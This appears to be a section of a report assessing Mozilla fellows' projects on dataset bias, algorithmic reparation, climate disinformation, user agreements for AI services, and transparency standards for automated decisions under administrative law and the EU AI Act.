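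Later studies support Birhane's view that biased data produces biased models, but they do not isolate the effect of dataset size. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues used software to label nearly 200 million images of people in that dataset by perceived gender and race. Men, and people who looked Black or Middle Eastern, appeared with crime-related content more often than expected. A simple linear calculation from the data predicted 60 to 70% of the gender bias in two kinds of model trained on it. Girrbach and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Al Sahili and others that found stronger gender and racial skew in models trained on the larger LAION dataset. They take this to suggest that a dataset's composition matters more than its scale, which also seems the better reading of Birhane's results.

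LAION withdrew its largest collection, LAION-5B, in 2023 and released a cleaned version in 2024. The immediate cause of the withdrawal was a report by Stanford researchers that the dataset contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. Birhane's audits therefore deserve little direct credit, although Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, link the withdrawal to earlier research on the dataset, including hers. They examined about 80,000 faces from the cleaned version and found that 50 to 60% were white and a majority were male.

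The 2023 papers are the clearest products of the fellowship, and both list Mozilla as one of Birhane's affiliations. The 2024 paper also lists Mozilla, but it appeared a year after she finished the fellowship, and its acknowledgments list Science Foundation Ireland as the source of her support.

Birhane stayed on at Mozilla as a consultant. By July 2024 she was its senior adviser in AI accountability, according to O'Brien's (2024) interview with her for the Associated Press, *AI industry is influencing the world*. In it, she called the increase in hateful content "a very conclusive finding," which is fair for these two datasets but too strong for scaling in general. She had "zero confidence" that the industry would take her recommendations, and said that companies act when the law requires it or their reputation suffers. Twitter's decision to drop its cropping algorithm fits her point about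 reputation.

### Williams on dating apps and algorithmic reparation

Besides the book, Williams planned further work on algorithmic reparation, the proposal that automated systems should redress structural inequality. She had helped develop the idea before the fellowship, in a 2021 paper with Jenny Davis and Michael Yang. Common methods for making machine learning fair try to treat groups alike, for example by hiding race from a system or equalizing its error rates. Davis, Williams and Yang argued that equal treatment is not enough in an unequal society, and that developers should build and adjust systems to undo existing disadvantages and scrap them where necessary.

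Suppose a dating app shows popular profiles to more people. If many users pass over Black women, the app will show their profiles to fewer people, even though it applies the same rule to everyone. A developer who only wanted equal treatment could leave the rule alone, but one who accepted algorithmic reparation would have to change it, perhaps by no longer ranking profiles by popularity.

Correcting bias is difficult because someone has to decide how much to correct and for whom. Users of a dating app may also object that the company is overriding their choices. Part of Williams's answer is that these choices are not purely private, because the apps influence how people see themselves and others.

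The book, which Mozilla first announced as *Automating Sexual Racism*, came out in early 2024 as *Not My Type: Automating Sexual Racism in Online Dating*. Williams set out to combine users' experiences with an analysis of racial beliefs about dating, and she argues that the platforms help to perpetuate discrimination. Users' accounts are good evidence of what they experience but weaker evidence of how the algorithms work, since a Black woman who gets few matches usually cannot tell whether the app hid her profile or other users rejected it. To distinguish between the two, researchers would need the companies' data on who saw which profiles.

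The plan included better access to data. The Mozilla Foundation said Williams would explore new ways to make platforms transparent and accountable to marginalized users. Mozilla does not report that any dating company gave her access to its data. The 2022 plan mentioned Mozilla's finding that Tinder charged some subscribers up to five times as much as others for the same service. This finding is a reason to distrust Tinder's algorithms, but it concerns prices and does not show racial bias in matching.

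Williams also ran workshops on algorithmic reparation and, by Mozilla's account, "created and tested" best practices for companies, technologists and scholars. Mozilla does not explain how she tested them or name a company that adopted them. She seems to have had more success with students. She told the Mozilla Foundation that after her talks at Nichols College and Harvard, among the first things students asked was what they could do to change these systems. In 2024 she also made her argument in *Time* magazine.

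The book appeared during Williams's fellowship, but Mozilla cannot have paid for all the work on it. She had a working title by 2022 and had already held fellowships at Notre Dame and Harvard.

### Regattieri on climate disinformation

Regattieri wanted to find out how social media algorithms spread climate disinformation and corporate greenwashing while giving less prominence to posts from climate activists in the Global South. She planned to work in Brazil with Indigenous people, traditional communities and quilombolas, members of Afro-Brazilian communities founded largely by people who had escaped slavery.

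The main product was to be the Climate Justice Echo Media Hub, which would publish material from the Brazilian movement and fact-check climate news. It would also collect data from Facebook, Instagram and Twitter and map how topics were related. This was a lot for one fellow, since it combined journalism with data research.

Mozilla did not mention the hub when it reviewed the fellows' work in September 2023. Regattieri may still have built it, but it is odd that Mozilla left out the most concrete thing she had promised. The mapping had become harder by then because Twitter had ended free access to the tool that researchers used to collect its data. Mozilla put the new price at more than $200,000.

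According to Mozilla's review, Regattieri was helping to lead a Brazilian campaign for rules on recommendation systems that spread false claims about the climate. She met with policymakers about the Freedom, Responsibility and Transparency on the Internet Bill, which would have given large platforms new duties over harmful content. She also analyzed the attack of January 8, 2023, when supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro stormed government buildings in Brasília. She connected it to an "information crisis" in which unequal power over technology and media did the most harm to marginalized groups.

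This change of emphasis was reasonable because the bill was close to a vote in spring 2023, and a study of recommendation algorithms published a year later would have come too late to influence it. But Brazil's lower house postponed the vote that May, and its speaker shelved the bill in 2024. Mozilla does not record what Regattieri proposed to the policymakers or whether they changed the bill in response.

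## Projects on user agreements, legal accountability and data ownership: Rakova, Sinha and Iyer

Regattieri's campaign depended on Brazil passing a new law. Rakova started with the contracts people already accept when they use online services, and Sinha started with rules courts already apply to governments. Both published detailed proposals, but neither they nor Mozilla names a company or legislature that has fully put one into practice. Iyer's project changed subject, and other people finished it.

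### Rakova's new kind of user agreement

In 2022 Rakova planned an open-source tool called Computational Terms of Service. The Mozilla Foundation said it would give people another way to settle disputes with consumer technology companies. Her project focused on recommender systems, the software that chooses what users see on large platforms.

By June she was working on a broader idea with Megan Ma of Stanford Law School and Renee Shelby of Google. In *Terms-we-Serve-with*, Rakova, Ma and Shelby (2022) proposed that companies write their user agreements together with the people their systems affect. They imagined a company, MetaForest, whose model helps landowners sell carbon credits by estimating the emissions their land saves. A "computable contract" would automatically check each estimate against the agreed terms, and farmers could challenge any estimate that seemed unfair.

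Rakova, Shelby and Ma (2023), in *Terms-we-Serve-with*, the full paper, dropped automatic checking as a separate element and settled on five "dimensions":

- **Co-constitution:** People affected by a system help draft its user agreement, and the company pays them for the work.
- **Addressing friction:** The company and these communities look for conflicts and likely failures, both before and after launch. They may also slow the product down on purpose, for example with a warning about who will see a user's data.
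- **Informed refusal:** Users can say no at any time, instead of consenting once to everything. Communities can also push back together, for example by auditing the system.
- **Complaint:** Users report harm to trusted organizations outside the company, and the agreement sets out in advance how the company will respond.
- **Disclosure-centered mediation:** The company admits its errors and apologizes, and an impartial mediator chosen by both sides helps them settle the dispute. The model is medicine, where patients often want an explanation and an apology after a mistake.

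The 2022 version was stronger in one respect because it offered "veto power," and MetaForest's agreement specified when the company had to retire a model. The 2023 paper emphasizes opting out more, which protects the person who leaves but may not change anything for everyone else.

The paper does not present a finished tool, although Mozilla still describes Rakova's project as one in its later list of fellows. Other researchers have since built something close to the original plan. In *Terminators* (2025), one AI agent extracts each promise and obligation from a company's terms of service, a second checks it against the source text, and a third plans how a user could test whether the company complies. A tool like this does not need the company's cooperation, but it can only check a company against terms the company wrote itself.

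### Contesting a chatbot's answer

Rakova (2023), in *Engaging on Responsible AI terms*, drafted clauses that companies could add to their agreements. Suppose a woman in South Africa asks a chatbot whether she can get a protection order against a man who sends her threatening messages. The chatbot wrongly answers that the law covers only physical stalking, and she waits three weeks before applying. With Rakova's clauses and the procedures in the 2023 paper, her case might go like this:

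1. Before the conversation starts, the app tells her that she is dealing with software, explains how it can fail and offers to connect her to a social worker. She can refuse individual terms, such as one that lets the company reuse her messages.
2. She reports the wrong answer through the app. An independent forum, which the agreement must name, verifies and reviews her report.
3. Staff confirm what happened, acknowledge it and follow up with her.
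4. If that does not settle the matter, it goes to mediation or arbitration. In mediation, the company explains the error and apologizes.
5. If she asks for damages, the company can use its limit on liability only where she shows no harm. Three weeks without protection would probably count as harm.

The last step would give her the most, because companies' terms often rule out damages for such failures. The other clauses are weaker than they look. Rakova leaves the name of the forum blank, sets no deadlines and does not say whether the forum can order the company to correct the system or pay. Arbitration is not much of a concession either, since many companies already require it to keep customers out of court.

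The comparison with medicine is also limited because a patient usually knows the doctor who apologizes, whereas an apology from a platform with millions of users could easily become a form letter. Rakova and colleagues accept that an apology is not enough and that justice also requires money, legal frameworks and institutions that can prevent a repeat.

### The pilot with Kwanele

The chatbot in the example resembles one that Rakova's team worked on. Kwanele, a South African organization, helps women and children report gender-based violence and get cases prosecuted. It wanted a chatbot to explain the law, guide users through reporting and offer emotional support. A bad answer in any of these areas can do serious harm.

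Rakova and colleagues recruited 15 experts, including Kwanele staff, academics and policymakers, for an online workshop. The participants split into five groups, one for each dimension, and talked for an hour. They wanted clear routes for escalating complaints, a more compassionate interface and better communication between the people who build the product and those who handle reports. According to Mozilla Foundation's *Designing Critical Feminist Interventions*, they also discussed what data would go to the police and worried that a user could feel alienated if a chatbot failed to understand her.

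These are sensible suggestions, but a one-hour discussion among experts is a small test of a framework about sharing power with users. Rakova and colleagues recruited participants through a Mozilla working group and do not list survivors of violence among the groups represented. They report that Kwanele "has taken steps towards a practical implementation" but do not publish an agreement that Kwanele put into force.

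Kwanele went on to build the chatbot. Mozilla's *Making trustworthy chatbots to support women plagued by violence and abuse* lists Kwanele as a winner of Mozilla's Responsible AI Challenge, so the pilot partner was not independent of Rakova's funder. Julius (2024), in *GRIT introduces AI chatbot to UCT staff and students*, reported that by July 2024 the app had been renamed Gender Rights in Tech (GRIT) and people at the University of Cape Town were testing the chatbot and giving feedback. Gender Links' *SA* describes a workshop with sex workers during the chatbot's development. This is closer to co-constitution than the expert workshop was, though users can help design a chatbot without having any say over its terms.

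### Why would a company agree?

Companies have little legal reason to negotiate with users. According to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), the requirements for turning terms of service into a valid contract are "currently minimal," even though courts may refuse to enforce some terms. A company that can bind its users with a click would give up a lot by letting them negotiate its liability. It would also have to track which terms each user had accepted, which would be expensive for a service with millions of users.

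In Mozilla Foundation's *Terms-we-Serve-with*, which calls the framework a "provocation," Rakova writes that AI builders often begin by asking, "How do you get a company to change?" She answers that they can start locally, with the communities they serve, and use the framework to prepare for new regulation. She also argues that negotiation can build trust, though it slows users down.

The argument from trust is plausible for an organization like Kwanele, because survivors will not report violence through an app they distrust. It is much less convincing for a large platform whose users stay because the people they know use it. Rakova and colleagues cite research by Zev Eigen in which people who could change even one term of a contract took an active part in negotiating it. This suggests that users would negotiate terms if offered the chance, but it does not give companies a reason to offer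 it.

Regulation could give companies a reason to adopt such agreements, and the 2023 paper asks policymakers to support them. But in 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, one of the proposals Rakova had hoped companies would prepare for. Funders could also make fair terms a condition of funding. Mozilla was well placed to try this with the startups in its own competition.

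As of September 2023, Rakova was mentoring startups in gender equity and health care to promote the framework and was seeking others with similar agreements, according to the Mozilla Foundation. The foundation did not name any that had adopted one.

### Sinha's standard for automated decisions

Post facto adequation also predates the fellowship. In *Navigating Transparency in EU's AI Act*, written in 2022, Sinha recalls co-presenting it at a conference in January 2019. Under this standard, an AI system may influence a high-risk decision only if a person can reach the same conclusion from the available data by ordinary reasoning.

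The idea comes from administrative law, which governs how public bodies use their power. Sinha explains the background in Mozilla Foundation's *A Public Administration Route to Algorithmic Transparency II*, the second of three essays from early 2024. Judges in common law countries were long reluctant to make officials explain their decisions. Sinha retells a story in which the English judge Lord Mansfield advised a colonial governor never to give reasons, because the governor's judgments would probably be right but his reasons would certainly be wrong.

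British courts later began to require reasons where fairness demanded them. Sinha lists three practical benefits: officials decide more accurately when they must write down their reasons, courts can review the decision, and the public can see that the law is applied consistently. He adds that people deserve to know why the state made a decision about them. Other legal systems have similar duties. In *Case 2 Unjustified Denial of a Licence* (2026), Xixin Wang notes that Chinese agencies must explain why they refuse a license and tell the applicant how to appeal, although the licensing law does not mention AI.

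The reasons also have to be relevant. Sinha's example is a British Home Secretary who considered public petitions when deciding how long two boys should be detained for murdering a toddler. The House of Lords overturned the decision because he should not have considered the petitions. However, courts seldom interfere with how much weight an official gives to each relevant factor.

### A refused benefit and a refused loan

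Suppose a city uses a model to screen applications for housing benefit, and the model recommends refusing a woman who has moved three times in two years. Under Sinha's proposal, the system would have to give a caseworker enough information to check the recommendation. That may include the applicant's data, the type of model and the factors that probably led to the result.

The caseworker needs to know the field and have the power to overrule the system. If the law makes eligibility depend on income and residence in the city, the number of moves cannot justify a refusal, and the caseworker must work through the applicant's income records. If she qualifies, the city pays. If she earns too much, the city can still refuse, but it has to record that reason in terms she can understand. She can challenge the decision, and a court can set it aside if it finds the reasons inadequate. Usually the city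 would then have to decide again, so she might still not get the benefit.

This scheme is harder to apply to a bank because borrowers cannot normally ask a court to review a private lender's decision in the same way. In Mozilla Foundation's *A Public Administration Route to Algorithmic Transparency, Part III*, Sinha concedes that the constitutional arguments for transparency in government do not apply to private companies. He bases his argument instead on the risk to the people affected, and wants lenders and other high-risk users to meet the standard before they deploy a system. A loan officer would review the applicant's income, debts and payment history, much as the caseworker did. But Sinha does not say what a borrower could do if the bank's reasons were inadequate.

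European data protection law fills part of this gap. Cutter's *Explain Yourself* describes a ruling by the EU's highest court that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. It also explains that human review often disappoints because companies save money on such systems partly by cutting the time or skill the work requires.

### Reasons composed afterwards

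Much research on AI transparency tries to explain how a model reached its output. Sinha proposed to "sidestep the black box" and ask whether the decision can be justified, which is a separate question. An engineer might show precisely that the benefits model penalized the woman for moving, but the refusal would still be unlawful. A caseworker might also justify a refusal properly without anyone knowing how the model worked.

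The main objection is that explanations composed after a model produces an output may have nothing to do with what caused it. According to Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, such explanations only approximate complex models, and become less reliable as complexity increases. They may be wrong, or lead people to trust a decision they should contest. On this view, a right to explanation works only if the model itself is interpretable.

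Sinha does not answer this objection directly in the second and third essays, but his standard implies a reply. If a caseworker reaches the decision independently, the city is relying on the caseworker's reasons, and what the model did matters less. This reply holds only if the review is genuine, and people who have already seen a recommendation tend to look for reasons to agree with it. Generative AI can also now write a plausible justification for almost anything. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) discusses the use of generative AI in government decisions. Sinha had earlier cited Pasquale's argument that giving reasons is an essential part of judging.

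Even honest review can miss discrimination. A lender's model might send mostly Black applicants for refusal, and an officer might find a sound reason in each file, such as a late payment. White applicants with the same late payments may have been approved without review. Each refusal would pass Sinha's test, but the pattern would still be unfair. He partly addresses this problem in his third essay, where he suggests using audits of a system's wider effects to support the reasons for individual decisions, and such audits seem essential here.

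Proper review is also expensive, because automation saves little if someone has to redo every decision. Sinha acknowledges in a footnote that human oversight raises "serious questions" about business models built on automating work. The standard would also rule out a model that finds real patterns too subtle for a person to confirm. That is reasonable when a family's housing is at stake, but perhaps not in medicine, where a more accurate model could save lives.

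In the 2024 essays, Sinha moves back toward explaining models. He asks first for systems interpretable enough to supply reasons and, where that is not possible, for independent human assessment. To identify the factors behind an output, he suggests approximating a complex model with a simple one around a single decision. Critics distrust this kind of explanation, so the caseworker relying on it could be checking the wrong factors.

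The legal scholar Rebecca Williams is also hopeful about administrative law but argues that it must become more sophisticated to deal with automated decisions. She points to errors that spread at scale and to systems that rely on correlation instead of causation. Both are hard to see in a single case file, which is where Sinha's test applies.

### Sinha and the EU AI Act

In 2022, Sinha argued that the draft AI Act used several meanings of transparency without defining them. Article 13 required high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for users to interpret their output. Article 14 required human oversight, and Article 52 required companies only to disclose that certain systems were AI. He proposed post facto adequation as the test for Articles 13 and 14.

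He developed the part on oversight in 2024. He argued that overseers should exercise judgment as a good official does, which includes noticing what was lost when someone's circumstances were turned into data, and that they also need the authority to override the system. He liked that Article 14 specified what oversight should achieve without prescribing a technique.

The Mozilla Foundation published the three essays between January 31 and February 14, 2024. The act's text was almost final by then, as EU negotiators had reached a political agreement the previous December. The final act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This resembles a duty to give reasons, but it does not require that a person be able to reach the same conclusion independently. Mozilla credits Sinha with publishing a policy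 proposal but not with changing the act.

Sinha had also planned to study transparency in finance and health technology, public administration, content moderation, the justice system and personal data processing. The essays cover the public and private sectors more generally. They may be extracts from an open-access publication that Mozilla's profile says he was still writing, since the third essay contains a stray reference to "Section V above." He also co-wrote a book chapter on group data rights, arguing that people sorted into a group by an automated system should be able to find out how it sorted them.

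### Iyer's two projects

Iyer's original plan, the most practical of the three, was to write a playbook showing African civil society groups and public institutions how to collect, store and process citizens' data responsibly and collaboratively. Mozilla presented it as a response to governments that had introduced digital identity and other biometric systems without consulting the public. Iyer had worked on the subject before; Stanford CCSRE's *Neema Iyer* lists a 2021 fellowship project on data governance in Africa.

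Her later project covered redress for online violence against women in Kenya, Uganda, South Africa and Senegal, according to her Mozilla Foundation profile. She also examined the legal protection available to them. She had relevant experience as a member of Facebook's Global Women's Safety Advisory Board, though she was therefore also advising one of the companies whose conduct was at issue.

Mozilla does not explain the change, but it says that Iyer's organization, Pollicy, completed the project under Sinha's lead. That and her listed term, 2022 only, make it more likely that she left before the work was done than that she had planned a short fellowship. The handover is also a rare documented case of one senior fellow taking over another's work.

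Iyer's profile lists one publication, *Principles of Afro Feminist AI Data*, which Pollicy released in 2023. Judging by its title, it is closer to the original plan than to the study of online violence. The profile doesn't list the playbook or a report on the four countries.
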